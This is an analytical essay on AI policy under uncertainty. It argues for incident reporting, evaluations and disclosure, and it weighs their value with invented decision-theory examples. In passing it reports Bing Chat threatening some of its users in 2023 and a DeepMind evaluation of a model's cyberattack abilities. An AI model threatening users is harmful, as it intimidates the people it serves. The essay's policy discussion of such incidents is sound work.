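# Incident reporting, evaluations and disclosure as AI policy for an uncertain future: the argument from learning which scenario holds

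## The argument for policies that produce information

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how fast the technology will change the world, and the best policy depends on who is right. Some expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Others think systems that outperform people at nearly everything could arrive within ten years. Each forecast describes a scenario, meaning one way AI and its effects could develop. In another scenario, progress stalls near its present level.

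One response is to begin with information-generating policies, which are rules or programmes whose main product is evidence about AI systems, their use or their harms. These are usually model evaluations, incident reporting and disclosure by developers. Supporters say that these measures help in every scenario, and that the evidence will show which scenario is real, so governments can decide later, with less guesswork, whether to adopt heavier measures. Computer scientists, lawyers and a co-founder of a leading AI company, some of whom agree about little else, have made this argument since early 2025.

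### Two scenarios and their conflicting remedies

Two publications from April 2025 represent the two sides of the disagreement. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors, describes a scenario in which AI systems take over more and more AI research, and capabilities rise very quickly once they have automated all of it. The result is what it calls strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay by contributors to both, published in Asterisk in November 2025, three of the *AI 2027* team gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, all later than 2027.

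*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, presents the rival picture. It was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect AI to have large effects. They distinguish inventing AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products, and they argue that each stage has its own speed limit. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, electricity barely showed in the productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their plants before they gained much from it. On this account, AI's economic effects will take decades even if the models improve fast.

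The two scenarios call for conflicting policies. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is nonproliferation, their word for policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download). If superintelligence is coming, such limits make sense, since a government can watch a handful of developers more easily than thousands. If AI is a normal technology, the same limits concentrate the market, and with it wealth and power. Many products would then depend on one model, so a single flaw would expose all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the world's copies of Microsoft Windows. Encouraging open-weight models makes a society with normal AI more resilient, but if superintelligence is coming, it might put an uncontrollable system into everyone's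 hands.

Compromise does not obviously help. A licensing regime at half strength would presumably concentrate the market and contain very little. Narayanan and Kapoor add, in a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the two forecasts rest on different causal accounts of how technology affects society, so if their own view is wrong, it is probably entirely wrong. They also reject the textbook method of assigning each scenario a probability, multiplying by the stakes and picking the policy with the best expected result. Car insurers can do this because they have records of past accidents, and poker players because they have an exact model of the deck. Policymakers have neither for AI, and forecasters' personal estimates of catastrophic risk often differ by orders of magnitude. Even a policymaker who doubts part of this objection and uses rough odds would find the best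 policy changing as the odds moved within the range that informed people defend, which is a reason to want better evidence.

Another approach is to look for measures whose merit does not depend on the scenario. A robust policy does acceptably well in every scenario considered. A no-regret policy meets the stricter test of being worth adopting in every scenario, so no later discovery would make it a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish robustness from value pluralism, the requirement that a policy be acceptable to people with different values. A licensing rule could be robust and still fail that requirement, because some citizens could reasonably reject the restriction on their freedom.

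### The three instruments

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Jack Clark, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic and works there, described a typical one in his newsletter *Import AI 405* (2025). Researchers at Google DeepMind studied 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, built 50 challenges that covered the stages of an attack, and gave them to an experimental version of the model Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model solved 12 challenges, none of them among the 12 that the researchers had rated hard. That result is long out of date, but it shows what evaluations produce, which is a score for a particular model on a particular set of tasks that later models can beat.

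An incident report describes a harm or near miss involving an AI system and is sent to an authority or made public. The AI Incident Database collects such reports from news stories, so it contains the incidents that journalists happened to notice. The case for requiring reports rests on episodes like that of Bing Chat, an assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023 and that soon began to threaten some of its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published an account of it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out that researchers could have learned from such an account which technical and institutional choices produced the behaviour, but that publishing it would not have served Microsoft's public relations.

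Disclosure covers the information a developer releases, voluntarily or by law, about its models, safety practices or internal use of AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to publish their policies for dealing with catastrophic risks. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) distinguishes such transparency requirements, which give information to the public, from reporting requirements, which send it to a government agency. Publication lets academics, campaigners and rival firms serve as unpaid analysts. Confidential reporting can cover more sensitive material because it does not expose trade secrets. Disclosure, evaluations and incident reporting overlap in practice, since a company may have to disclose the results of its own evaluations, and a duty to report incidents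 is a reporting requirement.

### Five premises and a conclusion

No single author sets out the whole argument in one place, but its parts fit together as follows.

1. The best policy depends on the scenario, and nobody yet knows which scenario holds.
2. Information-generating policies cost little in any scenario.
3. They yield evidence that differs between scenarios.
4. The evidence comes in time to affect the choice of policy.
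5. Someone can act on the evidence, and will.

Conclusion: information-generating policies are robust, and uniquely so, because they improve every later choice.

The first two premises already give most of the case for robustness, since a cheap measure can hardly turn out to be a disaster. The other three are needed to justify the word "uniquely". Many policies are cheap and harmless, and Clark's list of actions worth taking on any forecast includes chip manufacturing, electricity generation and better security at AI companies, none of which produces much evidence. If information deserves priority over these, it must be because it improves the next decision, and it does so only if the evidence distinguishes between scenarios, arrives early enough and reaches somebody who uses it.

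### Who defends which version

The joint essay gives the conclusion its most striking support, because it was written by people with opposite forecasts. Three of its points concern information. Point 8 says that frontier developers should be required to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should evaluate systems during and at the end of training, and that the law should protect whistleblowers better. Point 9 says that governments should build the expertise to track AI capabilities and their spread. Point 11 concerns a secret "intelligence explosion", in which a company automates its own research and hides the rapid gains that follow. *AI 2027* treats such an explosion as likely, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that shortages of real-world data and other outside constraints would hold it back. Both sides want companies to quickly give the public information on trends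 in capability, safety incidents and relevant evaluation results, so that people can check the forecasts against evidence.

This agreement is substantial evidence that the policies are robust, since each group judged them good within the scenario it believes in. But it covers only two scenarios and two groups of researchers. Nobody in the discussion spoke for the companies that would have to comply, or for the libertarian writers who want governments to do no more than enforce existing law.

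The defenders differ in how much uncertainty they need for the first premise. Narayanan and Kapoor make the strongest claim. They expect the camps to keep disagreeing indefinitely, because the dispute involves habits of reasoning as well as facts. *Broad Timelines*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, offers some support. It reproduces a graph in which the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus falls from about fifty years until AGI to about five within a five-year period, and it still finds substantial disagreement among experts. Winter and Bullock, lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, need only a real possibility, within the next ten years, of AI that would transform society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, together with deep uncertainty about its capabilities, risks and benefits. Their argument can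 therefore still persuade someone who thinks the normal scenario is much more likely, but not a reader who is certain that fast progress is hype. Bullock (2026) says he will not try to persuade that reader.

The second premise comes mainly from Casper and colleagues. They argue against the position, common in the debate over SB 1047, that lawmakers should wait for solid evidence of harm before they regulate. SB 1047 was an earlier Californian AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a rule that packets must carry nutrition facts is process regulation. They grant that thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone substantive regulation,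 but argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process regulation produces the evidence. Waiting is worse than neutral, since companies have a motive not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote ordinary legal advice warning firms that an engineer's worried email may be used against them in court.

In "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy", Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell propose "evidence-seeking" policy and list fifteen objectives, including risk assessments by developers and third parties, registration of the most capable models, and incident reporting. Of the seven jurisdictions they surveyed in February 2025, only the European Union had enacted a duty to report incidents. They name Narayanan and Kapoor among the people whose calls for evidence worry them, citing the pair's 2024 book, but by April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor were themselves recommending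 "evidence-seeking policies". The two argued that governments should treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself and weigh it alongside benefits and risks when judging any AI policy. They described transparency as "unconditionally helpful" for reducing risk and listed adverse event reporting among their no-regret policies.

Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the US Bureau of Industry and Security under President Biden would have obliged about five companies to send the bureau one email every few months. The rule never took effect, because President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. That is a small burden, but not every policy on these lists is so light. Clark puts a third-party evaluation industry on his no-regret list, but he puts mandatory third-party testing before release among the actions that governments would regret if progress proved slow,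 because it would add friction to development and invite a political backlash like the one SB 1047 met. His judgement calls for some caution, since he works for a company that would have to submit to such tests. Still, making a developer delay a product for testing is clearly a greater burden than making it file a report, so the second premise is safest for reports.

Even for reports, "no-regret" may be slightly too strong. Winter and Bullock concede that most of their programme will prove redundant if AI progress stalls, and they accept that waste. They would have governments spend almost without limit on the programme, because they think even a five per cent chance of improving the arrival of such a technology would repay the money many times over. Insurance is worth buying for the same reason, even if the house never burns down. In the terms defined earlier, the policy is robust, but it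 is not worth having in the plateau scenario.

A distinction that Narayanan and Kapoor draw between two kinds of uncertainty makes the third premise attractive. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a two per cent chance of striking the earth in 2032. The answer was already fixed, and further measurement revealed it. The chance of a nuclear war in the next decade is different, because much of what will decide it has not happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment, the possibility that an advanced AI system acts disastrously against its makers' intentions, in the same category as the asteroid, because they think research can establish whether the risk is zero. If uncertainty about which scenario holds is also of this kind, observation should eventually reveal the answer.

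The word "eventually" matters because near-term evidence may not show which scenario holds. The joint essay grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants from both camps looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none. For example, both sides expect AI systems to master most existing benchmarks within a few years, so mastery will not tell the scenarios apart. The premise requires discriminating evidence, meaning evidence that is much more likely to appear in one scenario than in the other. The essay ends by calling for measures that would supply it, which amounts to an admission that the two camps did not yet have them in late 2025.

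Winter and Bullock add most to the fourth premise. Their strategy, "radical optionality", is for governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and build the means to regulate well later. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, presented it as a third way between regulating and not regulating. Much of their case depends on lead times. Hiring scarce experts, setting up secure channels for testing and sharing information, and drafting flexible legal powers all take years, so a government that starts once the danger is unmistakable will probably start too late. Bullock therefore gives top priority to reporting duties, transparency mandates and whistleblower protection, partly because agencies learn to handle sensitive information through practice. Lead times also create a difficulty, because if the response takes years to build, the evidence has to arrive years before the harm. Clark drew a similar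 conclusion in March 2025, when he wrote that his no-regret measures would "almost certainly not" be enough if powerful systems arrived by the end of 2026 or in 2027.

### The objection to the fifth premise

Casper and colleagues come close to stating the fifth premise when they answer critics who fear that paperwork requirements will lead to bans. They reply that the information has no consequences unless decision-makers choose to act on it. This answers those critics well but leaves the premise undefended. They do, however, describe how the information could have an effect without new law. If courts can compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors, careless companies risk losing lawsuits, so the existence of records pushes firms to be more careful. But lawsuits usually follow an injury, so this offers the least protection against harms that nobody could compensate.

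For larger decisions the argument depends on governments acting, and its own advocates give reasons to doubt that they will. Winter and Bullock suppose that a dire and visible threat could make regulation politically inevitable. In the same essay they note that only 27 bills passed by Congress became law in 2023, that proposals for a federal evaluation regime had no serious chance of enactment although hardly anyone publicly opposes more testing, and that the federal government had until then passed no law on frontier AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that even the "easy" measures on which the camps agree will be hugely challenging in practice. LawAI's announcement, *Radical Optionality* (2026), says governments should rapidly build legal authorities, institutions and information channels. The proposals in the essay, however, mostly concern reporting, evaluation, security and hiring. Apart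 from a brief recommendation of if-then commitments, rules that take effect only when a stated trigger occurs, they include little that would let an official stop anything. The essay deliberately leaves out wider emergency powers for fear that governments would abuse them.

Evidence changes an outcome only if some person or body can act on it, through a legal power, an institution, a budget or some other means. If follow-through, the probability that someone takes the fitting action once the evidence warrants it, is close to zero, the outcome will be nearly the same as if nobody had collected the evidence, however cheap, clear and early it is. A government could run every programme on these lists, learn exactly which scenario it was in, and still do what it would have done without that knowledge. A warning would be worth most if progress is fast, but fast progress also leaves a legislature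 the least time to respond.

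## When information is worth having

Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, measures the value of information by how much better a decision-maker can expect a choice to turn out if some evidence arrives first. Howard (1966), in *Information Value Theory*, contrasted this measure with Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which the information in a message depends only on how improbable the message was. If losing everything on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally improbable, news of either carries the same information in Shannon's sense. An investor would pay far more for early news of the loss, and Howard's measure reflects this because it counts consequences as well as probabilities.

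### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a government must choose between light and strict rules for frontier developers, and only two scenarios are possible. Progress is gradual with probability 0.7 and fast with probability 0.3. Light rules cause no loss if progress is gradual but a loss of 100 if it is fast. Strict rules cause a loss of 20 if progress is gradual, through lost products and concentrated markets, and still leave a loss of 10 if it is fast. These numbers are invented to show how the parts of the argument depend on one another, and are not estimates of AI risk.

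| | Loss if gradual (0.7) | Loss if fast (0.3) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Strict rules | 20 | 10 | 17 |
| Better rule in each scenario | 0 | 10 | 3 |

Without further evidence the government should choose strict rules, which lose 17 on average against 30. If it knew the scenario before choosing, it would pick light rules in the gradual case and strict rules in the fast one, and lose only 3 on average. Perfect information is therefore worth 17 − 3 = 14. For evidence of any quality the formula is

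V = minₐ E[L(a, s)] − Eₑ[ minₐ E[L(a, s) | e] ]

where a is the policy, s the scenario, e the evidence, L the loss and E an average weighted by probability. The left-hand term is the expected loss of the best policy chosen now. The right-hand term is the expected loss when the government sees the evidence and then picks the best policy in light of it.

Howard imagined a company buying perfect information from a clairvoyant. The most it would pay the clairvoyant is also the most it should pay for any real investigation of the same question. In the example, no programme of evaluations could be worth more than 14, however well the government ran it.

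Actual evidence falls short of the ceiling. Suppose that some warning, perhaps an alarming evaluation result, sounds in 80% of fast worlds and in 20% of gradual ones. Bayes's rule, the standard way to revise a probability on new evidence, then gives these figures:

| | Chance of this result | Probability of fast progress | Expected loss, light rules | Expected loss, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
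| Warning | 0.38 | 0.63 | 63.2 | 13.7 |
| No warning | 0.62 | 0.10 | 9.7 | 19.0 |

The government now adopts strict rules after a warning and keeps light rules otherwise. Its expected loss is 0.38 × 13.7 + 0.62 × 9.7, or 11.2, so the warning is worth 17 − 11.2 = 5.8.

All of that value comes from the change of policy. Strict rules have the lower expected loss whenever the probability of fast progress exceeds about 18%. The warning matters because its absence lowers that probability from 30% to 10%, below the threshold. A weaker alarm might sound in 60% of fast worlds and 40% of gradual ones. Its silence would lower the probability only to 22%, so the government would adopt strict rules whether or not it sounded. Evidence can therefore differ between scenarios, as the third premise of the argument requires, and still be useless for the decision. The weaker alarm sounds 1.5 times as often in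 the fast scenario, but it has no value because it cannot change the policy.

The starting probability matters in the same way. A government that put the chance of fast progress below about 5% would keep light rules even after the stronger warning, and one that put it above about 47% would adopt strict rules even without a warning, so the alarm would change neither decision. Committed members of the two camps behind the joint essay in Asterisk may well hold probabilities outside that range. If so, they have little reason to want this kind of evidence for their own decisions, and would see its main benefit as persuading people who are still undecided.

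Information is also worth more when it gives its holder control over the outcome, as Howard's own example shows. A company bidding for a contract thought its cost equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. Its best bid was 1.25, with an expected profit of 27/96. Learning the cost in advance would add 1/96 to that profit, while learning the rival bid would add 27/96, although the range of possible rival bids was only twice as wide. Howard attributed the difference to control, since a company that knows the rival bid can decide whether it wins the contract, whereas knowing its own cost only lets it avoid unprofitable ones. A regulator likewise needs the power to act on what it learns, and without it even a precise finding about a model is worth little. Howard also found that knowing both quantities was worth 29/96, more than the two separate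 values combined, so a regulator who assesses evaluations and incident reports one at a time may undervalue the pair.

### Free evidence and a single decision-maker

The weaker alarm had no value, but it did no harm, because the government could ignore it. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, in general, free evidence never lowers a decision-maker's expected utility. Leonard Savage had shown the same in 1954. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

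Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* goes through the proof, and the table of warnings above shows its main step. A government that chooses now must apply one policy to both rows. Strict rules give an average loss of 0.38 × 13.7 + 0.62 × 19.0 = 17. A government that looks first gets the lower loss in each row, for an average of 11.2. The average loss from looking first can never exceed the lowest average loss from a single policy, and the two are equal only when one policy is best in every row.

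The proof assumes that the evidence is free, that the same choices remain available afterwards, and that learning does not change how well a policy works in a given scenario. It also assumes that the decision-maker updates her beliefs by the rules of probability and then chooses the option with the highest expected utility. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extended the result to evidence that the decision-maker only partly trusts. People reading incident reports are usually in this position.

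Schwarz thinks the theorem is false as usually stated, and he offers several counterexamples. In one, a reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because she enjoys suspense. A free plot summary would name the villain, so she would choose the biography and enjoy herself less. One reply, posted under his essay, is that reading a spoiled novel is a different act from reading an unspoiled one, so the case violates a condition of the theorem and doesn't disprove it. The reply matters little for policy, because a government still has to ask whether waiting to learn will make its options worse.

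Delay is the obvious way for that to happen. A developer might release a dangerous model's weights while the government waits for a warning, and strict rules adopted afterwards would achieve less. In the example, strict rules leave a loss of 10 in the fast scenario. If waiting raised that loss above about 34, adopting strict rules now would be better than learning first, even if the government were certain to act on the warning.

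In another of Schwarz's cases, a predictor has filled two boxes with money according to whether she expected the chooser to look out of a window. If he looks, he learns what she expected, and this leads him to pick a worse box than he would have picked without looking. Good's theorem applies to a single agent facing a world that does not respond to being studied. When several parties react to the evidence or to the search for it, free information can do harm.

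Good compared evidence with no evidence. The mathematician David Blackwell asked when one source of evidence is better than another. Blackwell, in *Comparison of Experiments*, a paper from 1951, called an experiment more informative than a rival if a decision-maker could use it to achieve every result that the rival made possible. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, extended an earlier equivalence proof to experiments with unlimited numbers of outcomes. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives three equivalent conditions for one experiment to dominate another:

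- The weaker experiment is a garbled version of the stronger one, meaning that adding random noise to the stronger one would reproduce it.
- Any strategy available with the weaker experiment is also available with the stronger one.
- Every decision-maker who maximises expected utility likes the stronger experiment at least as much, whatever her prior probabilities and whatever is at stake.

The two alarms in the example meet these conditions. The stronger alarm sounds in 80% of fast worlds and 20% of gradual ones. If a careless clerk reports the opposite of its reading one time in three, he will report an alarm in 60% of fast worlds and 40% of gradual ones. These are the weaker alarm's rates, so no government could have reason to prefer the weaker alarm.

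Many pairs of instruments have no such ranking. A third alarm might miss half of all fast worlds but sound in only 1% of gradual ones. To a government that gives fast progress a 30% chance, this cautious alarm is worth about 0.4, against 5.8 for the sensitive alarm, which sounds in 80% of fast worlds and 20% of gradual ones. At a 4% chance, the cautious alarm is worth 1.6 and the sensitive one is worth nothing. Sceptics of fast progress should therefore want evidence that almost never gives a false alarm, and people who already lean towards strict rules should want evidence whose absence reassures them. This means that people who disagree about scenarios may also disagree about which information to collect to settle the question.

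### Option value

Evidence that arrives later helps only if the choice is still open when it comes. Two papers from 1974 drew out the consequences for decisions that nobody can reverse, one by the French economist Claude Henry and the other by Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated their model in its simplest form. An owner can develop or preserve a tract of land in each of two periods, and land developed in period 1 stays developed. How valuable development and preservation will be in period 2 becomes known only when that period begins. Write B₁(1) and B₁(0) for the period 1 benefits of developing and preserving, and B₂(1) and B₂(0) for those of period 2. The owner can then expect:

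- B₁(1) + E[B₂(1)] from developing at once;
- B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0), B₂(1)}] from preserving now and choosing again once the benefits are known;
- B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0)], E[B₂(1)]} from preserving now but settling the period 2 choice on today's expectations.

Option value is the gain from choosing again with knowledge instead of deciding now on today's expectations. It is never negative, for the same mathematical reason that Good's theorem holds. Fisher admitted that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had replaced uncertain future benefits with their expected values. Doing so omits option value and makes irreversible development look better than it is.

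Fisher stressed that option value needs both learning and flexibility. An owner gains nothing by waiting unless she expects to learn something, and she has no use for what she learns if she cannot postpone the project. The OECD calls option value of this kind "quasi-option value" and describes it as the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible commitment. Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that quasi-option value can never exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole.

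Winter and Bullock's "radical optionality" applies this reasoning to AI law, with heavy regulation as the commitment to postpone. But whether postponing it keeps the choice open depends on which policy is harder to undo. Light rules keep the choice open if strict rules would create an agency and a compliance industry that no legislature will ever dismantle, but strict rules keep it open if light rules would let developers publish the weights of dangerous models, which nobody can recall. In the example, the option value is 5.8 either way, and it belongs to whichever policy the government can still reverse. The theory gives a reason to avoid irreversible steps, but it does not identify which steps are irreversible.

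Option value also has to outweigh what is lost by waiting, which Fisher's model includes in the benefits of period 1. The simple model allows only all-or-nothing choices, whereas rules for AI companies can be more or less strict. Hanemann found that some of his conclusions change when the decision-maker can choose a level of development. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* defends the more general claim that uncertainty and irreversibility favour keeping options open. It finds that this claim holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails for decision-makers who are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

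### Adding follow-through

Good's decision-maker always acts on what she learns. A government may be unable to, because it can lose power, lose a vote or run out of time, so the example needs two more numbers. Let q₀ be the chance that strict rules pass if the government seeks them now, and q₁ the chance that they pass if it seeks them after a warning. Light rules stay in place if the attempt fails, or if the government waits and no warning comes.

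A government that acts now loses 17 if it succeeds and 30 if it fails, so its expected loss is 30 − 13q₀, where q₀ is its chance of success. A government that learns first has an expected loss of 11.2 if it is sure to act on a warning and 30 if it is sure not to, or 30 − 18.8q₁ if it has a chance q₁ of acting. Learning first is therefore better only if q₁ exceeds about 0.69q₀. If strict rules would certainly pass today, the government should wait for the warning only if it has a better than 69% chance of passing them afterwards. If they have an even chance today, the chance afterwards must be better than about 35%.

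A shocking warning could well make strict rules easier to pass. If so, q₁ is larger than q₀ and the case for learning first is strong. It is also strong where q₀ is close to zero, because a government that cannot pass strict rules now gives up nothing by waiting. The case is weakest where a government could act today but expects its successors to be more divided or more dependent on the industry. If q₁ is zero, the expected loss is 30, the same as under light rules with no warning system. The information is then worth nothing, and the government has also given up its chance to pass strict rules earlier.

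Because follow-through multiplies the benefit of evidence, improving follow-through can reduce losses more than improving the evidence. If q₁ is 0.5, replacing the warning with a perfect one would leave an expected loss of 16.5, while keeping the imperfect warning and raising q₁ to 0.8 would leave about 15. The hiring, legal drafting and secure channels that Winter and Bullock recommend are partly ways to raise q₁, and on these numbers they may be worth funding before a better test.

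Nearly all of the gain comes from fast worlds, where a legislature has the least time. If we split q₁ into the chance of acting on a correct warning and the chance of acting on a false alarm, the expected loss is 30, minus 21.6 times the first chance, plus 2.8 times the second. A government that acts only when it has time to deliberate might respond mainly to false alarms, and would then do worse than one that ignored every warning.

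### Choosing without probabilities of risk

Narayanan and Kapoor reject numerical probabilities of AI risk, so they would object to the figure of 0.3. A government can respect their objection by keeping the losses and discarding the scenarios' probabilities. The regret of a policy in a scenario is its loss minus the smallest loss that any available policy would have produced there. A cautious government then picks the policy whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest.

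| | Regret if gradual | Regret if fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Strict rules now | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Learn first, q₁ = 1 | 4 | 18 | 18 |
| Learn first, q₁ = 0.5 | 2 | 54 | 54 |
| Learn first, q₁ = 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

The regret figures for learning first are averages within each scenario. In a fast world, a warning comes 80% of the time and the government acts on it with probability q₁, so the regret is 90 − 72q₁. In a gradual world the regret is only 4q₁, so the maximum is always in the fast world. If the government is certain to get strict rules today, learning first beats strict rules now only when 90 − 72q₁ is below 20, which requires q₁ above about 97%. If its chance of getting them today, q₀, is below about 80%, q₁ must be at least a quarter larger than q₀ to make up for the fast worlds in which no warning comes. With an even chance today, q₁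 must be at least 63% for learning first to have the lower worst-case regret, compared with 35% for it to have the lower expected loss.

So on these numbers, the method that seems to suit Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism about probabilities favours immediate strict rules much more than the method they reject does, because it ignores how likely each scenario is. It would rank strict rules above light ones even if fast progress had one chance in a thousand, when strict rules would lose about 20 on average and light rules 0.1. Few people would accept that ranking, and Narayanan and Kapoor would surely reject it.

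They would also dispute the losses. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI policies could do good or harm, that the size of the effect is uncertain too, and that limits on who can obtain powerful AI may make catastrophic risks worse. If the loss from strict rules in the gradual scenario is 60 instead of 20, learning first has the least regret once follow-through passes about 42%. The comparison of expected losses changes even more. Without evidence, light rules become the better choice, with an expected loss of 30 against 45 for strict rules, and learning first beats both for any q₁ above zero. The argument for learning first is therefore much easier to make to someone who expects large losses from strict rules, because that person would not adopt them today anyway. But a regret table based on disputed losses is no more reliable than a calculation based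 on disputed probabilities.

The table still depends on the warning's 80% and 20% rates and the follow-through q₁, which a strict sceptic might also reject. The worst case for learning first would then be a fast world in which the warning fails to sound. The regret there would be 90, the same as under light rules.

Philosophers have studied a middle position, in which the decision-maker has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Good's theorem then no longer holds. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, showed that under plausible rules for choosing with such imprecise beliefs, an agent may decline free evidence without being irrational. They prefer rules that permit her to decline it over rules that sometimes require her to. Instruments can still be compared without a single prior, using the test in *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) for when one experiment is more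 informative than another. This test is looser than Blackwell's, so it ranks at least as many pairs of instruments.

A government often doesn't need a precise probability of fast progress to decide whether to learn first. If follow-through is certain, learning first has a lower expected loss than both alternatives for every probability between about 5% and 47%, so the government only has to believe that the true probability lies in that range. Imperfect follow-through lowers the upper end, because the expected loss from failing to act on the warning grows with the probability of fast progress. At q₁ = 0.8, the upper end is about 34% for a government that could have strict rules now. Needing only a range answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, although their claim that forecasts differ by orders of magnitude suggests that some informed people's estimates will always fall outside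 the range.

### Where the robustness comes from

Under both methods, learning first without acting on what is learned gives the same results as light rules in every scenario. An information policy is therefore robust only to the extent that it improves later decisions. Adopting a cheap reporting rule may not be a mistake, but treating it as a response would be if AI advances quickly.

This conflicts a little with Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to weigh a policy's effect on evidence alongside its benefits and risks. They suggest, for instance, that open-weight models make research on risk easier, while proprietary models may be easier to monitor. These are good reasons to care about evidence, but in the formula evidence has value only through the losses it helps to avoid. A government that scored "reduces uncertainty" as a separate benefit would count the gain twice if the evidence led to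 action, and would count a gain that did not exist if it led to none.

The example leaves out a good deal, including the option of adopting strict rules now and relaxing them later. Suppose a government passes strict rules, keeps watching for the warning, and repeals the rules with probability r if no warning comes. The expected loss is then 30 − q₀(13 + 5.8r). If repeal is certain (r = 1), learning first has the lower expected loss only when q₁ is greater than q₀, whereas before it only had to exceed 0.69q₀. The better choice then depends on whether legislatures find it easier to tighten rules after a warning or to loosen them after a long quiet spell, which the calculation cannot settle.

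It also doesn't allow a second attempt. If a government could try for strict rules now, fail without harm, and try again after a warning, it should try now whenever q₁ is below about 69%, however small q₀ is. But a failed attempt often does harm, because it can harden the opposition, as some people think happened with SB 1047.

The example assumes a single warning that takes no resources to produce. In reality, evidence accumulates over years, progress could plateau as well as continue gradually or quickly, and companies must spend staff time producing the reports. Any such burden reduces the gain of 5.8, or the smaller gain left after imperfect follow-through, by the same amount. At q₁ = 0.75, learning first is better by only 1.1 for a government that could certainly adopt strict rules now, so a modest burden would reverse the choice.

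## Costs, harms and rival robust policies

Whether an information programme is worth having depends partly on its burden, which its defenders mostly describe without figures. Casper and colleagues answer the complaint that their fifteen objectives would overload developers by arguing that process rules usually burden firms less than limits on what they may build, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding practices, such as risk assessments. Bullock holds that light-touch information gathering does not significantly hinder innovation. Neither gives a figure in money or staff time. Winter and Bullock's count of five companies and one email every few months leaves out the work of preparing the email.

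Voluntary commitments give only limited support to the claim that requiring assessments would burden companies little. A legal requirement adds little burden for companies that already assess their models, but it also produces little new evidence from them. Most of the new evidence comes from companies that would otherwise have skipped the assessment or kept the result to themselves, and the requirement places a real burden on them.

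The fifteen objectives also differ widely in the burden they impose. Registering a model with an authority means filling in a form. An independent risk assessment means giving outsiders access to the model and letting them report what they find, and post-deployment monitoring continues for as long as people use the system. Rules often cover only companies that train models with more than a set amount of computation. Casper and colleagues accept that computation is a poor proxy for danger, but think a badly placed registration threshold would cause only some unnecessary paperwork. That is fair for a single year, but a fixed threshold covers more companies as training runs grow. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wants the EU to promote its AI safety rules abroad, but the think tank's 2026 report *AI Preparedness* suggests that the EU consider raising its own threshold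 of 10²⁵ operations.

CFG also wants the EU to simplify its digital laws, partly by reducing reporting obligations. It points out that about 30% of Europe's unicorns (private start-ups worth more than a billion dollars) moved abroad between 2008 and 2021, and that European start-ups drew 12% of the world's venture funding for AI in early 2024, against 74% for American ones. These figures don't measure the cost of reporting. They also predate the EU's AI Act coming into force, and CFG itself blames fragmented capital markets for much of the gap. Its main complaint about regulation is that duties are unclear and overlap, so one clear reporting rule would presumably cost firms less than the same duty spread across several laws.

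Governments bear costs too. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that up-to-date indicators of risk need steady funding, disciplined data collection and specialised analysts, and that without them monitoring becomes periodic check-ins that give no early warning. A programme can therefore be cheap because it has no staff to read the reports. The second premise, low cost, is doubtful once the staff who make reports useful are included, as it is for independent assessments.

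### Sensitive and dangerous information

A reporting regime gathers in one place information that thieves and hostile governments would want. Casper and colleagues want developers to document where their computing clusters are and, in general terms, how they protect their models. Authorities would receive the full documents and the public a redacted version. Redaction would keep the secrets from casual readers, but the agency's archive of full documents would be worth attacking.

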